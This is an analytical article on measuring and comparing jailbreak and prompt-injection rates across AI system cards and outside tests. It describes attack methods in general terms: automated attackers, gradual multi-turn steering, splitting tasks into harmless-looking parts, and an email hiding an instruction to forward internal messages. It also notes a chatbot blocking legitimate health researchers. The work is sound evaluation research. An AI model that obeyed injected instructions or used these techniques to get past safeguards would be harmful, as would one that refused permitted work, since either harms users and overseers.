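Developers defend a commercial chatbot by training the model to refuse harmful requests, adding a system prompt with safety instructions, running filters on messages, and watching for suspicious accounts. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers of this kind. A test of the model alone shows how well its training works, while a test with all the defenses on shows what an attacker using the product would face.

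Fable's filters complicate the measurement of jailbreak rates because they often pass a message to another model instead of blocking it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers queries on some topics, which happened in less than 5% of sessions on average when Fable 5 launched. The share can be much higher in a test consisting only of attacks. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser filters for approved organizations, so the two names are nearly interchangeable when the filters are off.

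Four of Anthropic's tests differ in almost every choice a tester can make:

| Test | Attempts and history | What the result counts | Judge | Outside filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful messages | One turn; attempts per message not stated | Messages that drew a harmless answer | Not named; strict grading | Off |
| Multi-turn conversations | History kept; in one group of tests, ten conversations per scenario | Conversations with appropriate behavior throughout | Separate rubric for each risk area | Off |
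| Malicious requests to a coding agent | Ten runs per request | Runs refused | Not named | Off |
| Automated attacker | Up to 400 calls, with the option to go back | Whether the attacker achieved its goal | Automatic check of the result | On |

### Harmful requests without the filters

For the single-message test, Anthropic uses requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. It does not describe them as disguised, so the result is closer to a baseline for plain requests than to the success rate of a jailbreak technique. Anthropic reports the share of harmless answers. Subtracting it from 100% gives the share of harmful ones:

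| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai website |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |

Fable 5.1 has the highest rate of the four models through the API, but on the website it is almost level with the lowest. The website's system prompt cut Fable 5.1's rate by a factor of 11, compared with 2.5 for Opus 5. A business that builds on the API with its own instructions can't assume it will get the website's rate.

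Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to give an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades such answers as harmful, even when they discourage drug use, because strict grading helps it find a wider variety of possible failures. A judge that checked only for useful help with the original request might have passed some of them.

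Anthropic doesn't give the number of requests with these results, and it refers readers to the Opus 5 card for most of the method. The margins of error are ±0.73 points for Fable 5.1 on the API and ±0.16 for Opus 5. If both are 95% intervals based on independent answers, they correspond to about 3,600 answers for Fable 5.1 and about 53,000 for Opus 5. Either Anthropic collected far fewer answers from Fable 5.1 or it calculated the two margins differently.

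A chatbot could get a perfect score on this test by refusing everything, so Anthropic also measures how often its models refuse harmless requests on the same topics. Fable 5.1 refused none of them on the API and 0.34% on the website, so the system prompt reduced harmful answers by nearly five percentage points while increasing needless refusals by a third of a point.

For multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe a fictional user's personality, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. If a model handled each turn well 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about 60% of ten-turn conversations.

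On suicide and self-harm, 99.3% of Fable 5.1's answers to single messages were harmless, but only 60% (±14 points) of its conversations were appropriate. With the website's system prompt, 94% were appropriate. The drop from 99.3% to 60% doesn't measure how much easier it is to jailbreak the model in a long conversation, because the single-message test measures only whether an answer facilitated harm. Anthropic also warns against comparing conversation scores between risk areas, since each has its own rubric. The rubric for influence operations (campaigns that secretly manipulate public opinion) counts even partial help as a failure.

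### Comparing a figure from OpenAI with one from Anthropic

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the current GPT-6.2 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests about hacking. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share of requests not refused therefore fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

That improvement may depend on where the requests came from. If OpenAI included jailbreaks because they had worked on Sol, the test would be harder for Sol than for a model that nobody had attacked when the requests were chosen. The 8.5% is also a rate of non-refusals, which isn't necessarily a jailbreak rate. For older models, OpenAI used an automatic grader to check whether an answer was unsafe under its policies, rather than whether the model refused.

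Anthropic's closest published figure is that Mythos 5.1, working as a coding agent, refused 90.3% of malicious requests about hacking. A reader might conclude that OpenAI's model is only slightly safer than Mythos 5.1.

| | GPT-6 Astra: 91.5% refused | Mythos 5.1: 90.3% refused |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Jailbreak tests about hacking | 61 malicious requests about hacking |
| Attempts per request | Not given with the figure | 10 |
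| Setting | Not given with the figure | Coding agent with its usual tools and system prompt |
| Outside filters | Not given with the figure | Off |

The 1.2-point gap is in any case smaller than the margin of error on Anthropic's figure. With ten runs of 61 requests, that margin is between ±2.3 points (if all requests are equally hard) and ±7.4 points (if each request always gets the same result).

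The larger problem is that the tests use different kinds of requests. OpenAI's are designed to get around the model's refusals, whereas Anthropic says only that its requests break its rules. If Anthropic's requests are undisguised, refusing 90.3% of them is a weaker result than refusing 91.5% of jailbreaks. But coding agents have tools and a different system prompt, and some of the 61 requests may be unusually hard to recognize as malicious.

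The attempt budget could matter even more. Mythos 5.1 did not refuse in an average of 9.7% of runs, so anywhere from 10% to 64% of requests could have gotten through at least once in ten runs. Anthropic could give the exact share by publishing the ten results for each request.

A fair comparison would need equivalent filters as well as matching requests, attempts and judges. OpenAI presents its figure as a result of better training, which suggests that it describes the model's own refusals, but readers would still need to know whether any filters were active. Anyone reproducing the figure would also need to know how OpenAI had classified the account, because OpenAI has trained Astra to adjust its behavior for users flagged as potentially high risk.

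### Attacks on the whole product

Anthropic's automated attacker works with the filters on. The attacker, an AI model without the usual safety training, stands in for a human tester. It gets a task whose success software can check, such as encrypting a victim's files, and may call the target model up to 400 times. It learns when a filter has blocked a message and can go back to an earlier point to try something else, but the deleted attempts still count toward the 400 calls. The result is therefore closer to a rate of success within 400 calls than to a rate per message.

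Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5 in this test. It had removed two tasks, added seven and updated the grader that catches cheating, so it reran the test on four models, with eight runs for each. Such changes are a good reason to compare models within one system card rather than across cards. Anthropic notes under several of its tables that figures for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it has updated the tests.

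Developers sometimes publish a rate for a single technique. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after a jailbreak, and Anthropic added a filter before restoring the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. An attacker who keeps rewording the message could still succeed, even with a 1% chance of getting through. The figure also doesn't measure how well the filter blocks other techniques.

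### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides an instruction in an email, document or web page that an AI agent reads while doing a task. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward a month of internal messages. The injection gets the agent to act against its user, whereas a jailbroken model does something forbidden on its user's behalf, so averaging jailbreak and prompt injection rates would make no sense.

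An attacker can also repeat an attempt across many targets instead of retrying against one. If the same email goes to a thousand inboxes and succeeds against 0.1% of the agents reading them, it compromises one agent on average, even though none received it twice.

The security company Gray Swan built a prompt-injection test with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The last column shows what the formula for success within K attempts would give if every scenario were equally hard.

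| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, equally hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Allowing 15 attempts raises each rate by a factor of 10 to 12. When the chance per attempt is this small, the chance of success within K attempts is almost K times as large. The increase here is less than 15-fold mainly because some scenarios are easier than others, though for Fable 5.1 rounding may explain the whole difference. Anthropic's breakdown of the runs shows five successes in 7,124, or 0.07%, and the formula then gives 1.05% within 15 attempts.

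For Fable 5, the same breakdown doesn't match the 0.6% in the series. Attacks succeeded on 1.13% of the runs that another model took over and 1.43% of the runs that Fable 5 handled itself. Since 60% of runs were in the first group, the overall rate should be about 1.25%, about twice the figure in the series. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The series may give every scenario equal weight while the breakdown pools all the runs, but readers can't check this without the results for each scenario.

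Anthropic says that Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate among other companies' models, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and that most others were between 24% and 53%. These gaps are large, but the test conditions differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their standard filters on and without defenses specific to prompt injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. The mix of scenarios also affects the rates. Fable 5.1's rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% when it controlled a computer's screen but 0.3% in coding, and Gray Swan didn't test Qwen 3.8 on the screen-control scenarios.

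Anthropic leaves out models that were targets in the competitions, because attackers had tailored some of the attacks to them. The same problem would arise in any jailbreak test that reused prompts developed against one of the models being compared.

### What 200 attempts add

Gray Swan also has an automated attacker that makes 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic publishes both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Developers rarely publish both for jailbreaks. The table gives the results for a stronger version of the attacker in coding and for a separate test of screen control. All the models used extended reasoning. The second figure in each pair is the result with a filter that looks for injected instructions.

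| Test and model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Fable 5.1 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 90.93% → 18.21% | 40 → 40 of 40 |
| Coding, Sonnet 5 | 19.47% → 15.76% | 36 → 35 of 40 |
| Screen control, Fable 5.1 | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Screen control, Opus 5 | 0.18% → 0.18% | 1 → 1 of 14 |

In coding, the filter stopped more than three-quarters of the attacks that had worked on Fable 5.1, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, down from 38. The filter is therefore very useful against an attacker who has one attempt but offers almost no protection against one who has 200.

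In the screen-control results, the models' ranking depends on whether one counts successful attempts or scenarios with at least one success. Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5, but the successes against Fable 5.1 were in two scenarios and those against Opus 5 were all in one. Anthropic rightly treats the difference in successful attempts as noise, and the difference in scenarios is no more reliable.

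Reported settings can also be wrong. Gray Swan found that runs it had labeled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used extended reasoning because the default in Anthropic's API had changed. For Opus 5 in the screen-control test, the corrected rates were 0.18% with reasoning and 3.57% without it.

In the coding test, the model named in the table did not always answer the requests. Fable's hacking filter sent about 64% of them to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were on answers from Opus 4.8, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With a weaker version of the attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, so the 9.26% success rate that Anthropic lists for Fable 5.1 almost entirely measures the older model.

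A rate that includes these substitutions is the right one for a Fable user, since they happen in the product too, but it is a poor measure of how well Fable 5.1 itself resists attacks. The zero successes in 2,826 requests don't settle that either, because the filter determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered and may have diverted the most dangerous ones.

Anthropic calls the 200-attempt tests deliberately generous to the attacker. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it later attacked, whereas real attackers usually don't know the exact setup. Repeated attempts also make real attackers easier to detect. Anthropic publishes the results anyway because a model can do well against a fixed list of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

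Its browser test has that weakness because it uses attacks developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7. With Fable 5.1's strongest safeguards on, all ten attempts failed in each of 110 scenarios. Counting each scenario once, the 95% upper limit on the share of such scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 2.7%, but a new attack could succeed more often.

### Hours of expert work

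Some developers also report how long skilled people tried to jailbreak a model. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Each task was to reproduce an attack on a publicly known software flaw. Anthropic reports that the testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many tasks) and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

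Hours can reflect an attacker's effort better than the number of messages, because an expert may spend a day planning a single conversation. But zero successes in 74 hours is still consistent with a rate of up to about one every 25 hours, which is the 95% upper limit if successes come at a steady average rate. A different team might also be faster, and other people could copy a jailbreak in a minute even if an expert needed a week to find it.

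The result also depends on what counts as a success. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks over four tasks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided one was permitted work on fixing a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into parts that each looked defensive or educational. Six produced no working attack, and in the remaining four, the testers completed the attack with help from a second, less capable AI model.

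The same testing can therefore yield a count of 11, ten, four or zero. Zero is correct for what Fable 5.1 did alone, but attackers can use more than one model. Anthropic replies that it expects less capable models to produce comparable results unaided. Running those models on the same four tasks without Fable 5.1 would test this and show how much its answers had contributed.

Gray Swan's automated attacker also tried to get information on 100 harmful questions and 100 questions whose answers could have good or bad uses. It got useful information on none of the harmful questions and two of the others. Another hired company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts about hacking and got nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon. These prompts were not all independent attempts at one request, so the usual formula can't be used to calculate a success rate from this result.

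### Bounties and counts of jailbreaks

A bounty program produces a count of accepted submissions. If nobody wins one of OpenAI's prizes for jailbreaks involving biological weapons, for example, the model may be robust, or few skilled people may have entered. A useful report would give the number of participants, the hours they spent, the number of submissions and the reasons any were rejected.

Anthropic has opened a program on the bounty platform HackerOne where people can submit possible hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. The company that runs such a program also decides which reports are valid. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic found that some of the answers came from another model and that the rest contained only public information. Some of those examples might still have counted as jailbreaks under a rule that includes any forbidden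 answer from the product.

Jailbreak counts also grow with testing time. 0DIN, the bounty company, counted 130 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. It treats the fall as progress but describes 11 as a minimum, because its testing ended early when Anthropic suspended access to the model. Rates based on the same list of attacks, each tried the same number of times, would be easier to interpret.

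### Severity instead of frequency

Anthropic has also proposed a scale for the seriousness of hacking-related jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each jailbreak is scored on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The scores add up to an initial level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

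The company's reason is that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. A success rate counts an answer with no practical value the same as one that enables a major attack. The scale rates a jailbreak CJS-0 if it offers no gain over existing tools, however often it works. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. That would have been severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but it rates CJS-0 today because ordinary scanners detect it.

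Reliability affects the score on this scale only indirectly. A technique gets a lower score if it produces many useless answers and only an expert can pick out the good ones. A jailbreak that works once in 100 attempts could still be rated critical if the attacker can easily recognize the one that succeeded.

In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026), Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, as it did for Fable 5.1. That statement could be true with any number of jailbreaks at lower levels, including CJS-3 (high). Readers would learn much more from a count of jailbreaks at each level and the hours and attempts spent looking for them.

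## How outside testers compare chatbots from different companies

Each developer designs its own tests, so its figures are a poor guide to whether its chatbot is safer than a rival's. An outside tester can give every chatbot the same test. The resulting ranking holds for that test, but the percentages still depend on the tester's choices.

### One message or a whole conversation

Two researchers at Cisco published one of the largest comparisons in May 2026. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models, meaning models that outsiders can use but not download. Each received 2,006 single messages, 30,090 in all, and the 15 models together went through 1,456 multi-turn conversations. Cisco's blog post on the test gives these success rates:

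| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Five Claude models (versions 4.5 and 4.6) | 2.2% to 3.6% | 11.2% to 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The multi-turn rate ranged from 35 percentage points lower than the single-turn rate for Amazon's Nova Lite to 55 points higher for Gemini 3 Pro. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models, although its single-turn rate was more than ten times GPT-5.4's.

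Settings mattered as much as the choice of company. The list includes Grok 4.1 Fast twice, once with reasoning (working through a request before answering) and once without. Turning reasoning on cut its multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%, a difference that a ranking by model name alone would hide.

The gap between single-turn and multi-turn results is harder to interpret than the differences between models. An attacker who may send several messages can always start with one that works on its own, so extra turns can't lower the best attacker's success rate. Nova 2 Lite's drop from 34.1% in the single-turn test to 7.9% in the multi-turn test must therefore come partly from other differences between the tests, such as the requests, the wording or how Cisco counted successes. Many of the single-turn failures involved profanity, hate speech or specialized advice.

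Cisco counts 6,986 multi-turn attacks in the 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. The post doesn't define an attack, but the multi-turn rate is probably a share of attacks rather than conversations, because GPT-5.4's exact rate of 24.68% equals 115 out of 466, and no whole number out of 97 gives that figure. If so, Nova 2 Lite's 7.9% represents about 37 successes. With about five attacks per conversation, these could have come from as few as eight conversations or as many as 37.

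The right comparison also depends on whether the multi-turn rate is a share of attacks or a share of conversations. If it is a share of attacks, it can be compared with the single-turn rate, which would mean that conversations made the Claude models several times easier to jailbreak. If it is a share of conversations, it should be compared with the chance that at least one of five separate messages succeeds. Assuming all requests were equally hard, that chance would be 10% to 17% at the Claude models' single-turn rates, almost the same as the multi-turn range in the table. For GPT-5.4 it would be 13%, about half the multi-turn rate.

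Some multi-turn attacks succeed on the first turn. At one level of *APort Vault*, the test of payment agents, 51.6% of 3,408 multi-turn trials ended in a payment on the first turn. Testers could separate these cases by publishing the turn on which each success occurred. Cisco does break its results down by five families of strategy, and within each family the attack success rate was 80 to 89 percentage points higher for the most vulnerable model than for the least vulnerable.

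In its post, Cisco argues that companies need protection outside the model. Cisco sells a product that provides this protection, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

*Death by a Thousand Prompts*, an earlier Cisco study by Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to Help Net Security's *How attackers use patience to push past AI guardrails*, it used 1,024 single messages per model and nearly 500 conversations. Single-turn attacks had an average success rate in the low teens, in percent, while multi-turn attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time. The later study used nearly twice as many prompts, so comparing the two studies' success rates doesn't isolate the effect of keeping a model closed.

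In July 2026, Cisco tested chatbots with questions about biological weapons. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that the researchers obtained information from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering the conversation gradually. That figure is the length of a successful conversation, not a measure of how many others failed. The article's headline also mentions success rates of 88%, which matches the May result for Grok without reasoning. That result covered many kinds of attack, so it isn't a rate for biological weapons alone.

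### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on many requests. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 through the developers' APIs, including any filters applied there. They randomly combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced tester assembled 500 more. Each jailbreak is a fixed template that can carry any request, so it doesn't adapt to the model's replies.

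The test set has 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and hacking. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one domain, or 54 of the 72. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, also calls such a jailbreak reliable.

"Reliable" here means that a jailbreak works on many different requests, not that it works every time on the same one. Suppose a template has a 50% chance of success on every request. With one attempt per request, it would succeed on about 36 of 72 and almost never qualify. With two attempts, it would average 54 and qualify about half the time. The rule excludes such a template, even though an attacker who can repeat messages would find it very useful.

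To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and dropped it from that domain if it worked on fewer than four. They tried the remaining jailbreaks on 24 other requests, again dropping any that worked on fewer than half, and then tried the rest on the full 72. The first screen rejects few effective jailbreaks, since one with a 75% success rate would pass it 97% of the time.

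| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 by an expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok, 77% of the expert's jailbreaks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones.

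The zeros are strong evidence that Fable 5 and Sol resisted these techniques better than the other two, but they don't rule out a universal jailbreak. With no successes among 1,000 random combinations, the 95% upper limit on the share that would work is 0.3%. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could still succeed. Timm and colleagues also didn't test attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be especially effective against well-defended models.

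### What the dollar figures include

The $58 for Grok is the amount that FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who needs only one. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and tests the promising ones on 103, enough to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one with reasonable confidence. In simplified form,

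$$\text{cost}\approx c\,\big[8+s\,(103-8)\big]\times n\times d$$

where c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of candidates that pass the first screen, n is the average number of candidates tried before one is confirmed, and d is a correction for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen and one in 40 is confirmed. Each candidate then takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the search costs $35. If the successful jailbreaks are mostly variations on one idea, with a d of 3, it costs $105.

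The price varies considerably with the method. For hacking requests on Grok 4.5, the announcement gives $24, the formula gives $206, and a version without the first screen gives $954. Grok remained the cheapest model to jailbreak and Gemini the next cheapest under all the settings the researchers tried, so the ranking is more dependable than any of the prices. The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

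The $14,000 is a lower limit that depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. Under FAR.AI's formula, testing ten times as many jailbreaks without success would raise the limit tenfold, even if the model stayed the same. The same limit appears for biological requests on Grok 4.5, although 63 jailbreaks at $58 each imply that random search on Grok cost only about $3,700 across all five domains. The limit therefore seems to be shared across models, and we can't use it to tell whether Fable 5 or Sol is safer.

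The full report found no universal biology jailbreak on Grok 4.5. This also contradicts FAR.AI's announcement, which says $58 was enough to extract harmful information in every domain tested.

### Judge errors and filters in the FAR.AI test

Three AI judges scored each answer, which counted as a successful jailbreak only if all three rated it a success. Staff checked the judges against 600 answers that people had labeled. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

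The misses matter because a jailbreak has to score 75% to count. If the judges missed the same share of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak would need to work on about 98% of requests to reach that score. In biology, where they missed 33%, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would average only 67%. The judges probably miss fewer of the detailed answers that a strong jailbreak produces, and ten biology jailbreaks did qualify on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of qualifying biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

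Timm and colleagues argue that judge errors don't affect the comparison between models. They could compare the rates of missed jailbreaks only for Grok and Gemini, because their sample of 200 answers from Claude and GPT models contained no real jailbreaks for the judges to miss. Even so, judge errors are unlikely to explain a gap between zero and several hundred jailbreaks.

The researchers also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak and counted it as answered if any reply qualified. Grok answered 15 of 360 requests, Gemini and Sol one each, and Fable none. Gemini and Sol therefore looked equally safe against someone who repeats a plain request, although 231 of the expert's jailbreaks were universal on Gemini and none were on Sol.

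Anthropic's filters blocked all the plain requests before Fable 5 could reply. That is a good result for the product, but it doesn't show how the model would have responded without the filters. A product can also do well on this leaderboard by blocking too much, because the test includes no harmless requests. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

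### Seventeen products in 2024

The Palo Alto Networks test of 17 web products dates from November 2024, so it is useful mainly as an example of method. The company's Unit 42 research team chose products from a venture capital firm's list of popular AI websites and used each one's default model. The researchers typed the prompts and judged the answers by hand. The design included 25 attempts (five prompts, each sent five times) for each combination of eight goals and eight strategies, or 27,200 attempts across the 17 products.

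Palo Alto Networks pooled the attempts from all the products. For malware, 28.3% of single-turn attempts and 54.6% of multi-turn attempts succeeded, which suggests that longer conversations are more dangerous.

Multi-turn attacks have the higher average success rate, but the best single-turn strategy for malware succeeded on 73.9% of attempts and the best multi-turn strategy on 56.7%. The single-turn average combines six strategies, some of which rarely worked, while the multi-turn average combines only two, which the researchers had chosen for their effectiveness. An attacker would use the best strategy available, which here is a single-turn one, so the averages are misleading. The researchers acknowledge that their selection may have biased the comparison.

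Pooling results across products also hides differences between them, as it did with the one product that leaked training data. Palo Alto Networks withheld the products' names to avoid giving false impressions of particular providers, so its results can't help anyone choose between the products. The company sells security products and promotes them in the article.

### One attack plan from each of four chatbots

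The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has no product to sell, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026, as described earlier. Its investigators got a plan for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid from each of them in under 12 hours. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), all four platforms had at some point refused, removed information or suspended an account, but investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques.

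GAO put more work into checking the answers than most testers do. Investigators used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to verify that the plans were feasible. GAO notes that the information wasn't new, but the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. A judge that looked only for secret information would have recorded no successes.

According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators ran the experiment once per platform. The result shows that each platform could produce such a plan, but not how often it would. At 95% confidence, one success in one run is consistent with a true success rate as low as 5% per run.

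A run can also contain any number of attempts. If an investigator sent 40 messages an hour for 12 hours and each had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 99% chance that at least one succeeded. A chatbot that complied with half the messages would get the same entry in GAO's table.

Readers also cannot use the test to rank the four companies, because the two scenarios may not be equally difficult and GAO labels the platforms A to D without revealing which is which. ABC News reports that the companies told GAO they had improved their safeguards since the tests, but one new run on each platform would not be enough to measure the improvement.

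The Center for Countering Digital Hate's test of ten chatbots comes closer to measuring frequency. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes how the center's researchers, working with CNN, posed as users interested in violence. The news site SOFX reports that Claude refused in 68% of its responses and Snapchat's My AI in 54%. These rates measure how often the chatbots refuse users who reveal a violent purpose. Claude could refuse most such questions and still give GAO a plan after hours of effort to bypass its safeguards.

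### How long government testers need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its experts take to jailbreak a model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of its researchers, reports that the institute jailbroke every leading model it tested. The time required can still distinguish between models when the success rate is 100% for all of them. For some models, that time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

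The time experts need to jailbreak a model also depends on the topic. Davies gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Comparing one model's time on biology with another's on ordinary crime could suggest a thirtyfold difference in safety even if the two models were equally well defended. The experts' skill and tools also affect the time, so an improvement is most convincing when the same team tests both models.

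More capable models were not reliably safer. Davies found that scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

The Gray Swan test that the UK institute and its US counterpart helped build covers prompt injection, so its rates can't be combined with these jailbreak times.

### Which results can be compared

The table sets these protocols beside those of the developers. A dash marks a detail missing from the tester's summary or system card.

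| Test | Requests and attempts | What the result counts | Conversation history | Judge | System tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, single-turn | 2,006 messages per model | Successful messages | None | – | 15 named models |
| Cisco, multi-turn | About 97 conversations per model | Apparently successful attacks, about five per conversation | Kept within a conversation | – | Same 15 models |
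| FAR.AI (Timm and colleagues) | 1,500 jailbreaks, on up to 72 requests per domain | Jailbreaks that work on at least 54 of 72 | Each attempt separate | Three AI judges | Four named models, API filters on |
| Palo Alto Networks | 25 attempts per strategy, goal and product | Successful attempts, pooled | – | People | 17 unnamed websites |
| GAO | One run of under 12 hours per platform | One feasible plan | – | Investigators and experts | Four platforms, results anonymous |
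| UK institute (Davies) | As long as needed | Time to a jailbreak | – | – | Leading models |
| Anthropic, single messages | – | Harmless answers | None | Strict grading | Its own models, filters off |
| Anthropic, coding agent | 61 hacking requests, ten runs each | Refused runs | Each run separate | – | Its own models, filters off |
| Anthropic, automated attacker | Up to 400 calls per run | Goal achieved | Kept, with the option to go back | Automatic check | Its own models, filters on |
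| Trajectory Labs for Anthropic | Four tasks, about 74 hours | Complete working attacks | – | Testers, then Anthropic | Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI, hacking jailbreaks | – | Refused requests | – | – | Its own models |

The safest comparisons are between models in the same row. Cisco used the same messages to measure single-turn rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and FAR.AI used the same jailbreaks and judges for its Grok and Gemini counts. These comparisons may not hold for newer models or other settings.

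Rankings are safer to compare across rows than percentages. Claude and GPT models were harder to jailbreak than Gemini and Grok models in both Cisco's multi-turn test and FAR.AI's test. The two teams used different attacks, model versions and definitions of success, so their agreement is better evidence of a real difference between the companies' safeguards than either result alone. Their agreement doesn't show how many times safer one company's models are.

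In two tests that used plain requests, Anthropic reported harmful answers to 3.06% of single messages sent to Fable 5, while FAR.AI got none from 360 requests, even with ten tries at each. The results may differ because Anthropic had switched its filters off, covered a wider range of topics and graded strictly. Sending the same requests with the filters on and off would show how much of the difference is due to the filters.

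The UK institute's times and Trajectory Labs' 74 hours both measure expert effort, but the ratio between them is not a measure of progress. Trajectory Labs was trying to reproduce complete attacks on software, whereas the institute's times include much easier kinds of harmful content.

The most similar results in different rows may be the most misleading. Cisco's single-turn success rates for Claude models were 2.2% to 3.6%, and Anthropic's rates of harmful answers to single messages sent through the API were 3.1% to 5.3%. These results don't confirm each other, because Cisco used adversarial prompts on older models, whereas Anthropic apparently sent plain requests to newer ones.
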